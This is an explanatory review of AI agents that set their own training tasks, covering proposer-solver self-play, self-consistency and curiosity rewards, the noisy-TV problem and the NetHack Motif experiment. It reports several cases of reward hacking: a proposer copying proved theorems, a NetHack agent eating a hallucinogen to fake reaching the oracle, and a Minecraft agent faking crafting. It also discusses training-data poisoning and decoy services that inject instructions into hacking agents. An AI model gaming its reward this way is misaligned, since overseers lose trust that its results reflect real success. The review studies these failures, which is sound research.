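# Conflicting and adversarial feedback in agents that set their own learning tasks

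## How an agent that sets its own tasks learns, and where its feedback can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. People usually write both the tasks and the scoring rule. Some agents now set their own tasks, attempt them, and learn from rewards that people supply only in part or not at all. The resulting sequence of tasks is called a self-generated curriculum, and in most designs it changes as the agent improves.

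Such a system can train for weeks without anyone reading its tasks or checking its answers. This makes it cheap to run, but it also means an error in the reward can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Once round the loop

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model trains on small Python programs that it writes itself. As the proposer, the model writes a program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program, and the output becomes the correct answer. A task filter then decides whether the task may enter the training pool. Its strict setting admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output on two runs. As the solver, the model sees the program and the input and makes 16 separate attempts to predict the output. Each attempt earns a reward, as does the proposer, and an update then adjusts the model in both roles,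 so the solver is slightly different in the next round of tasks.

Other papers call the proposer a Challenger, Conjecturer, Questioner or teacher, and some train two separate models. The papers differ more in their scoring. A grounded reward comes from a check outside the model, such as running the code or compiling a formal proof. An intrinsic reward comes only from the system's own states or outputs. One example is the curiosity reward, which an agent earns for encountering something new or hard to predict. Where no mechanical check exists, a second AI model may act as a judge and score the answers.

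Some of these signals are more trustworthy than others. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank formal proof checkers highest, followed by program execution and tests, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. They find that systems with higher-ranked signals show stronger self-improvement, though they present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

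### Why designers want this, and where it came from

The practical reason for agents to set their own tasks is that training needs a large supply of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reinforcement learning run for a single model that generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. A fixed collection of tasks also becomes less useful over time, because the solver learns little from tasks it always gets right. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, add that human tasks may teach little to a system that has overtaken people, and Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, call the reliance on human tasks and labels a bottleneck. More broadly, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience.

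The evidence is stronger for reducing human supervision than for removing it. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave a proposer a few human-labelled questions as examples and mixed such questions into the solver's training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero, which uses no human questions. The method used 5 percent of a collection of 232,000 questions, and a model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0.

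The idea itself predates language models. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, trace it through decades of work on artificial evolution and on robots that develop as children do, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, a 2013 proposal for a learner that keeps inventing new problems for itself. The direct ancestor of the proposer and solver is asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced. Two controllers, Alice and Bob, take turns moving the same agent. Alice sets a task by doing something: walking down a corridor, say, or opening a door and switching off a light. Bob must then undo it, or repeat it from the same starting point. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the steps that each takes and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant,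 the rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A).$$

Bob earns more reward when he is quick, and Alice earns more when Bob is slow. Subtracting $t_A$ is important because it favors tasks that Alice can do quickly. When Bob fails, the scheme sets $t_B$ to the time that Alice left over, so Alice's reward becomes $\gamma(t_{\max} - 2t_A)$, where $t_{\max}$ is the length limit of the episode. With a limit of 30 steps, if Bob fails a task that took Alice 3 steps, she receives $24\gamma$, but if he fails one that took her 10 steps, she receives only $10\gamma$. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is roughly what a good teacher would pick.

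Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that, in a finite world with no randomness, Alice must earn nothing once neither side can improve while the other stays fixed. If she earned a positive reward, Bob would be slower than her on some task and could improve by copying her route. Bob must also know the shortest route between any two states, because Alice could earn reward by exploiting any remaining weakness. The argument does not establish whether training reaches this point. Another group, working on a related scheme, judged the method inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that instability would require a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, which they thought unlikely in practice. In their test in a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob early on but held him back later because he never saw a long trip, whereas a trained Alice kept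 lengthening the trips.

Alice can only set tasks that Alice has just carried out. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGO*, dropped that restriction. Their teacher looks at a grid maze and names a square that the student must reach or change. Nothing guarantees that the goal is possible, so the reward has to discourage impossible ones:

$$r^T = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the student succeeds in } t^* \text{ steps or more} \\ -\beta & \text{if it succeeds sooner, or never} \end{cases}$$

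The threshold $t^*$ rises by one after the student needs more than $t^*$ steps to reach each of ten goals in a row. On some of the hardest mazes, this method was the only one in the comparison that ever reached the environment's own reward.

In 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero used language models for both roles, each starting from a pretrained model and no human tasks. This created a new difficulty, because a model can write a question that has several answers, or none, without any sign of it in the text.

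### Two objectives and one update rule

In symbols, write $\tau$ for a task and $a$ for an attempt. The solver, with parameters $\theta$, maximises its average reward over the pool $\mathcal{D}$ of tasks that passed the filter. The proposer, with parameters $\phi$, maximises its average reward over everything it proposes:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_S(a,\tau)\big], \qquad \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R_P(\tau)\big].$$

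The proposer's reward $R_P$ usually depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that count as correct. Pu and colleagues set the reward to $1 - s$, so a task that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight gives a reward of 0.75. Taken literally, this formula gives the full reward of 1 for a task that nobody can solve. Absolute Zero therefore sets the reward to zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and R-Zero gives the highest reward at a solve rate of one half.

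These systems avoid both extremes because of their update rule, which in most of them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The solver makes a group of attempts at the same task. GRPO takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. The update makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a small language model, describes the routine remedy of filtering tasks by solve rate and filtering again between stages as the model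 improves.

Difficulty is still a crude measure of a task's value. *CompassPlay* (2026) observes that two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills. Its proposer gets a higher reward when training on the new task would push the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In coding self-play, this reward beat the $1 - s$ reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs of each.

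### When agreement stands in for truth

Many questions have no interpreter that can check their answers. A common substitute is the self-consistency reward, which scores an attempt by whether its answer matches those of other attempts at the same question. In the graded form that Pu and colleagues use, an answer that appears $k$ times among $n$ attempts earns $k/n$. R-Zero uses an all-or-nothing form, which gives 1 to the most common answer and 0 to any other. Both forms assume that correct attempts will agree and that mistaken ones will give different answers.

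Sometimes several attempts contain the same mistake. Suppose that, of 16 attempts at one question, 12 give the same wrong answer, three give different wrong answers, and one is correct. The table shows the reward for each attempt and the advantage that GRPO computes from it, first under the self-consistency reward and then under a grounded one.

| Attempts | Self-consistency reward | Advantage | Grounded reward | Advantage |
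|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with the same wrong answer | 12/16 each | +0.58 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 3 with different wrong answers | 1/16 each | −1.73 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 1 correct | 1/16 | −1.73 | 1 | +3.87 |

A grounded reward strongly reinforces the only correct attempt. The self-consistency reward instead makes the shared error more likely and the correct answer less likely, so later groups may contain 14 copies of the error, then 16. At that point every attempt earns the maximum reward, the advantages are all zero, and training on this question stops with a perfect score and a wrong answer. The self-consistency reward reinforces whatever answer the majority gives, so it would have helped if the 12 matching attempts had been correct.

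If agreement decides what counts as solved, the proposer's reward is distorted too. The question above then has a solve rate of 12/16, which gives the proposer a reward of 0.25 under the $1 - s$ rule. The true solve rate is 1/16, which would give a reward of 0.94. The question is therefore treated as easy even though the solver almost always gets it wrong.

### Conflict, error and opposition

Conflicting feedback means two or more reward signals that favour different behaviour in the same situation. The student in AMIGo gets one reward from the teacher for reaching the named square and another from the environment for finishing the maze, and training adds the two. If the square lies to the left and the exit to the right, the student's direction depends on the sum. Signals can conflict even when neither is faulty. A designer can often resolve the conflict by changing the weights or phasing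 one signal out.

Reweighting does not help when the signal is wrong and nothing contradicts it, as with the 12 identical errors. Chen and colleagues call the general pattern a self-confirming loop and stress that it "needs no adversary". Grounded rewards can be wrong too. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* warns that a model will learn a shortcut if the checker accepts it, and that small checker errors can dominate training once the model solves nearly everything else. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the measured reward while failing at its purpose, and proposers do it as readily as solvers. In *CompassPlay*'s work on theorem proving, the proposer saw an already proved theorem and earned its reward when training on the new theorem resembled training on the old one. It could score most reliably by restating the old theorem with the names changed. In a single run, 96 percent of the eligible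 proposals were near-copies by the 75th iteration; multiplying the reward by a novelty score suppressed the copying. Errors of this kind can lead to collapse, a lasting fall in real performance or in the variety of tasks, often while the measured reward stays high.

Adversarial feedback comes from a party, inside or outside the system, whose aim opposes the learner's success or the designer's intent. By that definition the ordinary proposer is an adversary, since its reward rises as the solver's success falls. Designers build it that way on purpose, because a proposer rewarded for the solver's success would set tasks the solver had already mastered. Campero and colleagues call their teacher "constructively adversarial".

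Limits on how the proposer can earn reward keep the opposition constructive. Alice's own steps count against her, AMIGo penalizes the proposer for unreachable goals, and Absolute Zero gives it no reward for unsolved tasks. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes two more measures from later versions of asymmetric self-play. Designers can subtract reward from Alice for goals they consider undesirable, and Bob can learn from Alice's own route after he fails. These measures constrain only a proposer whose reward the designer sets. An outsider who plants data, tasks or rewards in the training stream, known as poisoning, is not constrained by them and can pick tasks that the solver learns easily and that teach it the wrong thing.

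## Curiosity rewards and random noise

An agent in a maze or a video game may take thousands of steps before the environment gives it any reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A curiosity reward fills this gap by rewarding the agent for events it failed to predict. In effect, the agent sets its own tasks, because it keeps returning to whatever it predicts badly. Ordinary randomness in the environment can mislead the agent, even without a separate proposer or an opponent.

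### Reward by prediction error

At each step the agent receives an observation $x_t$, such as a frame of a game, and takes an action $a_t$. A neural network $f$ predicts the next observation from these two. The environment then produces the real one, and the size of the mistake becomes the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared error:

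$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is a second network that condenses each frame into a short list of numbers, because predicting raw pixels worked badly in the paper's tests. The network $f$ then trains on what happened, so the same event earns a smaller reward next time. The agent learns to go where $f$'s prediction errors are still large.

Rewarding prediction error works well as long as the errors come from inexperience. Suppose a room contains a wall of brightness 1. The network first predicts 0, and its error halves after each visit. Elsewhere, a screen shows either +1 or −1 at random. The best prediction for the screen is 0, halfway between the two values, and it is off by 1 every time.

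| Visit | Reward in the room | Reward at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Total over 100 visits | 1.33 | 100 |

On the first visit, the two places give the same reward. By the third, the screen gives 16 times as much reward as the room, so an agent that maximizes reward will stay at the screen. Further training cannot lower the screen's reward, because the network already makes the best prediction available.

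A curiosity reward can also be $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the outcome. A screen that shows one of eight equally likely pictures at each step therefore keeps giving 3 bits of reward per step, while a screen with two equally likely pictures gives only 1 bit, so the agent gets more reward from watching the more random screen.

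Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. More data can reduce the error in the room, which comes from epistemic uncertainty, but not the error at the screen, which comes from aleatoric uncertainty. Prediction error does not distinguish between them. A source that is not truly random can have the same effect if the model is too small to predict it or the agent's view hides part of the world.

### The television in the maze

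The 2018 study trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no game score and no signal that a game had ended. With one choice of $\phi$, the agents scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games, and in Super Mario Bros. an agent discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out new sights along the path to success. Losing also sends the player back to the opening screen, which the agent already predicts well, so a curious agent tends to avoid losing. The alignment between curiosity and success is a property of the games, and in a few of them, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

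Noise caused no visible trouble in these games, so the team built a test for it. The agent started in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal worth +1. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

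This is a simple case of conflicting feedback, in which the curiosity reward favored changing channels and the task reward favored the exit. The task reward probably explains why some runs recovered, because an agent that reached the goal by chance then had a reason to leave the television. The published curves average only three runs each, so they are better evidence of a large delay than of how often agents escape.

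### Random network distillation

Later the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. They froze a network with random weights, the target, and trained a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output for the current frame. The predictor's error is the curiosity reward, which is large on unfamiliar frames and shrinks as they become familiar. The predictor doesn't have to forecast future frames, and it can in principle learn the right output because the target always gives the same output for the same frame.

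The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. Random network distillation reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with an average human score of 4,753. The same learner scored 2,497 without any curiosity reward and 400 when the curiosity reward came from predicting the next observation. The agent that scored 400 ended up oscillating between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, a standard setting that stops agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. Next to a doorway, the agent therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. This randomness had the same effect as a noisy TV, although no one had added it for that purpose.

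The new method's advantage varied across other games. On Private Eye it scored 8,666, compared with 33 for next-observation prediction, but on Venture the scores were close (1,859 and 1,712), and on Pitfall! neither method found any positive reward.

Burda and colleagues' agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge but rarely finished it. To finish, a player must save two keys for the last two doors, although using them on nearer doors gives an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method could not coordinate decisions over long periods. They also noticed that once an agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates, which they called "dancing with skulls". They suggested that this may happen because dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they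 stay rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus.

Fixing the target's output for each frame only partly solved the noise problem, because a screen that never shows the same picture twice keeps supplying frames that the predictor has not seen.

The score on Montezuma's Revenge is also weak evidence about exploration in general. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) compared several curiosity-like bonuses and found that the newer ones, by themselves, did no better than an older method based on estimated visit counts. On the other hard games, the bonuses performed about as well as an agent that occasionally takes a random action, except for one that did worse. Across the larger collection of Atari games, methods that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse overall.

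### Separating noise from ignorance

A more direct remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict both the next observation and how far randomness was likely to throw that prediction off. Their reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted noise. In the example above, a correct noise estimate of 1 would cancel the screen's reward. But the agent still favors the noise until the network has enough experience to estimate it accurately. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) instead gave the model information extracted after the event, so that it did not have to predict what could not be known beforehand.

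Another approach is to reward learning progress, which is how much a prediction improves, instead of prediction error. In the example, the agent earns 0.75 on its second visit to the room and 0.19 on its third, and its total reward from the room approaches 1. It earns nothing from the screen, because its predictions there never improve. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but versions for large neural networks required a lot of computation.

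Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, proposed a cheaper version. One network predicts the next observation, as before. A second network, $g$, learns how large the first network's errors were before its latest update. If $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the current mean squared error, the curiosity reward is

$$r = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon.$$

Hou and colleagues show why a second network works better than a saved copy of the old predictor. Comparing errors with a single earlier predictor can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something, and averaging over earlier errors prevents this. Under their assumptions, which include simple Gaussian noise, the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information.

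The method was tested in an altered version of Mountain Car, a task in which a car moves through a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random numbers in place of its true position and speed. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
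|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation error | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The last row is the most striking because its reward is one of those from the 2018 maze study. Ignoring what the agent cannot control offers little protection when the agent can switch on the noise. The new method's lead with noise, 67.0 against 61.0, is small given how widely its results varied between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points). Without noise, four other methods explored more. The evidence is therefore better for robustness to noise than for faster exploration in general.

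Results in richer environments are similar. Hou and colleagues tested agents in three versions of a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 reachable states: one without added noise, one with a flickering wall, and one in which standing still produced a random photograph. Their agent visited an average of 1,347.6 states across the three versions, 7.6 percent more than the next best method, although another method did slightly better in the maze without noise. They also tested Atari games with idle actions that produced random photographs. On Space Invaders, their agent's score fell by only 3.9 percent, while the method that had scored best on the unaltered game lost all of its score.

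Two papers from 2026 address how to measure uncertainty. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* presents a controlled test for measures of learning progress. An agent chooses among groups of tasks. Tasks in noisier groups have more equally valid answers, so between 0 and 75 percent of the label noise is irreducible, depending on the group. A good measure should steer the agent toward what it can still learn.

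*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) analyzes the opposite failure, in which an agent stops exploring because of how its designer modeled the noise. In a simple linear world where every measurement is equally noisy, the agent expects to gain the same amount of information whatever it does. The curiosity term in its objective is therefore constant and has no effect on its behavior. Exploration returns only if the agent's location affects how noisy its measurements are.

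### Tasks that are learnable but trivial

Learning progress can also guide the choice among whole tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that tests the agent periodically and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one slower to respond than the other. The gap between them measures progress. If the fast average is 0.30 and the slow one is 0.10, the agent is improving and should practice that task more. A mastered task and an impossible one both have a gap of zero. The method magnifies gaps on tasks with low success rates. It also ignores the sign of the gap, so a task the agent is forgetting gets more practice too.

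Rewarding learning progress can also favor trivial tasks, because they are learnable too. An agent that can collect two pieces of wood can learn to collect three, then four, and make real progress each time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware in slightly new patterns indefinitely. No formula based on success rates can distinguish such a task from a useful one.

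OMNI uses a language model to decide which tasks are interesting enough to learn. The model receives a list of tasks the agent already does well, along with a few examples of good choices, and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. Tasks it labels boring keep only a thousandth of their sampling weight. The assumption is that a model trained on human writing has learned enough about what people find worthwhile to make useful choices.

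In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the experimenters mixed 15 interesting tasks with 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed and 90 boring ones that repeated a task with a different number, such as collecting more logs. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned when the agent's success rate reached 20 percent, or 60 percent in the kitchen.

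| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, learning progress accounts for most of the gain because it steers the agent away from impossible tasks. The language model adds a further useful gain, even when the count includes the boring tasks it held back. However, the experimenters created the boring tasks by changing numbers, a pattern that a language model can easily spot. In the kitchen, the language model wrote OMNI's new tasks, while learning progress alone was tested with random ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of interesting tasks from the effect of feasible ones. In BabyAI, the average success rate over all tasks stayed below 1 percent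 for every method.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), one language model invents a task for a simulated robot, and another writes the program that defines the surroundings, the reward and a separate test of success. The system then compares the task with similar ones in an archive and discards it if it adds nothing new. Otherwise, the robot trains on the task, and the system records the success or failure in the archive, where later proposals can draw on it. For example, after the robot failed to get through a field of obstacles, the system proposed a course with fewer of them. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one as uninteresting.

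Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no instructions to seek interesting tasks and no interestingness check. The full system produced a significantly wider variety of tasks, though these runs skipped training and assumed the robot would master every task. In runs with real training, the full system also had a higher count of new, solved and interesting tasks. That count relies on a language model to classify tasks as interesting, so it favors a system built around such judgments.

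The success test is a more practical concern. In a study with 50 participants, its verdicts agreed with human evaluations 72.7 percent of the time. The test does not feed into the robot's reward, which makes it harder for the robot to exploit. But it decides what the archive records as learned, and later tasks build on that record, so a wrong verdict can steer the curriculum toward tasks that depend on skills the robot does not have.

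### Distracting a curious agent on purpose

The researchers in the maze experiment installed the television themselves, and someone else who controlled part of an agent's environment could presumably do the same. *Deceptive Games* (2018) argues that a curiosity reward "in itself makes the AI susceptible to deception", and suggests a game that punishes players for exploring. It also distinguishes random noise from noise placed to cause as much trouble as possible. Its own test games mostly use the score to deceive agents instead. There appears to be no published test of a deliberate lure on an agent with a curiosity reward, so the risk is inferred from how these rewards work.

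Judging by the reward formulas, any steady source of randomness within reach should lure an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. Randomness alone should not work if the reward is for learning progress, and the attacker would need an endless supply of patterns that are easy to learn but useless. OMNI's measure of progress may allow an easier attack. Because it doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, an attacker could sabotage a task the agent had mastered, and the falling success rate would lead the agent to practice that task more. The reward that Hou and colleagues use is less exposed to this attack, since a sudden rise in error makes it negative before any relearning can make up the loss. If a language model chooses the tasks, a lure would have to be something that model rates as interesting. Unlike poisoning, all of these attacks mainly waste training time.

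The closest experiments involve language-model agents that look for security flaws. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes fake services with deliberate weaknesses that attract an attacking agent. When the agent breaks into one, the service returns hidden instructions meant to redirect it. The researchers observed that agents were easier to manipulate after they had made some progress toward their goal. *AgentLSD* (2026) plants false clues in security puzzles to draw an agent away from the real vulnerability. These agents pursue an assigned goal and receive no curiosity reward, so they are only an analogy for curious agents.

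## The NetHack agent that combined an AI-made reward with the game's reward

OMNI used a language model to choose an agent's tasks. At about the same time, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used one to judge what happened within a single game. They trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, with a reward distilled from Llama 2's judgments of the game's messages. When they added this reward to the game's own, the agent reached a goal that no earlier agent had made progress toward without human demonstrations, but it did so through a loophole. Llama 2 is long outdated, but the case is still useful because the experimenters also tried each reward separately, reworded the prompt and closed the loophole, which makes it possible to work out what went wrong.

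### From game messages to a reward

NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game. The player explores it level by level, fights monsters and must eat to avoid starving. The game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens.", on 10 to 20 percent of screens. Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs of screens from games played by agents at different stages of training. For each pair, they asked the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 which message was the better sign of progress. The model first described NetHack, then compared the two messages, and could answer "none" instead of choosing one.

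In one published answer, the model ranked a message about a staircase and a helmet above one about solid stone. Its explanation was that stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon, but the message described stairs going up. The ranking was still sensible, and training used it without the explanation.

A much smaller network, the reward model, then learned to reproduce these choices. It gives each message $m$ a score $r_\phi(m)$, and the scores imply a probability that Llama 2 prefers message $a$ to message $b$:

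$$P_\phi(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(a)}}{e^{r_\phi(a)} + e^{r_\phi(b)}}$$

A one-point lead, for example, implies a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Training minimizes $-\log P_\phi(a \succ b)$ on pairs where Llama 2 chose $a$, and $-\log P_\phi(b \succ a)$ where it chose $b$. When Llama 2 answered "none", the loss is the average of the two, which pulls the scores together.

The agent received a processed version of the score:

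$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)\,/\,N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. With $\beta = 3$, the reward for a message falls to an eighth the second time it appears and a thousandth the tenth time. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, chasing objects they could not use with their available actions. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, so the lower half of the scores is set to zero. This removes noise, but it also removes negative feedback. Messages about kicking the pet kitten scored near the bottom, but they earned zero instead of a penalty.

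The final reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{game}}$$

Neither Llama 2 nor the reward model changed while the agent trained, unlike the judges in some later systems.

On the standard task of maximizing the game score, an agent trained on the AI-made reward alone scored higher than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The AI-made reward also led to play that looked more human. The score gives points for killing the pet that accompanies the player, and the score-trained agent killed it in 99.4 percent of games. The agent trained on the AI-made reward killed it in 33.4 percent of games, although this rate varied widely between runs.

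The method needs preferences that a reward model can learn. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) used it as a baseline in a setting where agents choose their own goals. The reward model predicted held-out preferences correctly 50.2 percent of the time, no better than chance, so the agent learned nothing from the resulting bonus.

### How the agent found the oracle

The oracle is a character who lives several levels down. In the oracle task, the agent earns 50 for getting next to the oracle and nothing before that. One of the paper's two lead authors, D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, listed the results for each reward. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found the oracle and learned nothing. An agent trained on the AI-made reward alone played carefully and explored, but never found the oracle either. The agent trained on the sum succeeded about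 30 percent of the time. (A later retelling by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, puts the figure at 40 percent.)

When the team watched the successful games, they saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until a monster called a yellow mold appeared. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a randomly chosen creature. The agent then stood beside an ordinary monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the oracle. The success check only tests for the oracle's symbol in a neighboring cell, so it marked the task complete.

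A reader of D'Oro's post objected that this should rarely work. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so the agent would need to spend about 137 turns beside a dangerous creature for a 30 percent chance of seeing the oracle. The other lead author then found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated creature without using any game time, so the agent could press it repeatedly without giving the monster a chance to attack.

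In this task the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ were 0.1 and 10, so success earned 500 points while a new message typically earned a fraction of a point. The team also added an action to the game that eats a random item from the inventory, because the standard version blocked most eating. This change may have made the loophole easier to find. It probably does not explain why only the combined reward led to the loophole, since the comparison appears to have used the same altered game for every reward.

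Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt to Llama 2. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", mentioned improvement toward the goal, and invited comments on uncertainty. They again added the resulting reward to the game's, and an agent trained with both learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task.

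### Conflict or competence?

The paper calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can lead to aligned behavior separately but misaligned behavior when added together. The description fits what the team observed, but it implies more about the game's reward than the results show. An agent trained on that reward alone never earned it, legitimately or otherwise, so its behavior, which D'Oro describes as aligned but incompetent, can't show whether the reward is sound.

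Suppose an agent can behave in three ways, with all numbers in this example invented. Going down to find the oracle wins a 50-point prize 10 percent of the time, so the prize is worth 5 points on average. Hallucinating wins it 30 percent of the time, so the prize is worth 15.

| Behavior | AI-made reward | Game's reward | Sum | Sum with a corrected check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores carefully near the start | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
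| Goes down to find the oracle | 7 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Eats the hallucinogen and waits | 4 | 15 | 19 | 4 |

Hallucinating ranks first under the sum, but it already ranks first under the game's reward alone. An agent trained only on the game's reward would also prefer hallucinating if it could survive long enough to discover it. In this example, the AI-made reward counts against the hack but gives the agent the skill to carry it out.

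Adding two rewards can also favor a harmful behavior that neither reward ranks first. Suppose one behavior scores 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 7 under both. The third ranks first only under the sum, with 14 against 10 for each of the others. If it were harmful, the harm would come from the combination, and correcting either reward alone might not remove it.

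The NetHack evidence points to a flaw in the game's reward for the task. The team built a corrected task, "oracle-sober", in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. An agent trained on the sum of the AI-made reward and the game's reward still solved it, though less often than the original. The AI-made reward was therefore compatible with the intended goal once the success check measured that goal. The lower success rate also suggests that these agents found the task harder to solve without hallucinating, which would explain why training on the original task led them to hallucinate.

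The messages that the reward model scored highest include those for killing various monsters and being asked whether to eat a corpse. The hack requires both steps, so rewarding them could have helped the agent develop the skill. Dharna and colleagues likewise read the case as a more competent agent exposing a flaw that earlier agents had been too weak to find. Agents trained with feedback from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also completed the original task far more consistently than those trained with the 7- and 13-billion versions. Since agents mostly completed it by hallucinating, better feedback apparently made the hack more frequent.

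Competence does not explain everything, because the reworded prompt also produced a competent agent. Both routes led to the same prize, and small differences in the AI-made reward seem to have determined which one the agent found first. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in Minecraft, where an agent pretrained on a broad collection of human play learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. This triggered the reward but left the item unusable. An agent that started from a model specialized in the first few minutes of play did not learn to do this, and the researchers suspected that it had stronger habits of crafting properly.

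The two rewards were in some conflict in the narrow sense. As the agent waited on the first level, its messages repeated and lost their value, so the AI-made reward favored moving on to new levels while the game's faulty check favored staying. But that conflict did not cause the hack, and giving more weight to the AI-made reward would not necessarily have fixed it. In the invented example, hallucinating scores highest until the weight on the AI-made reward reaches 2.5, and above that, careful exploration near the start does. Finding the oracle does not score highest at any weight.

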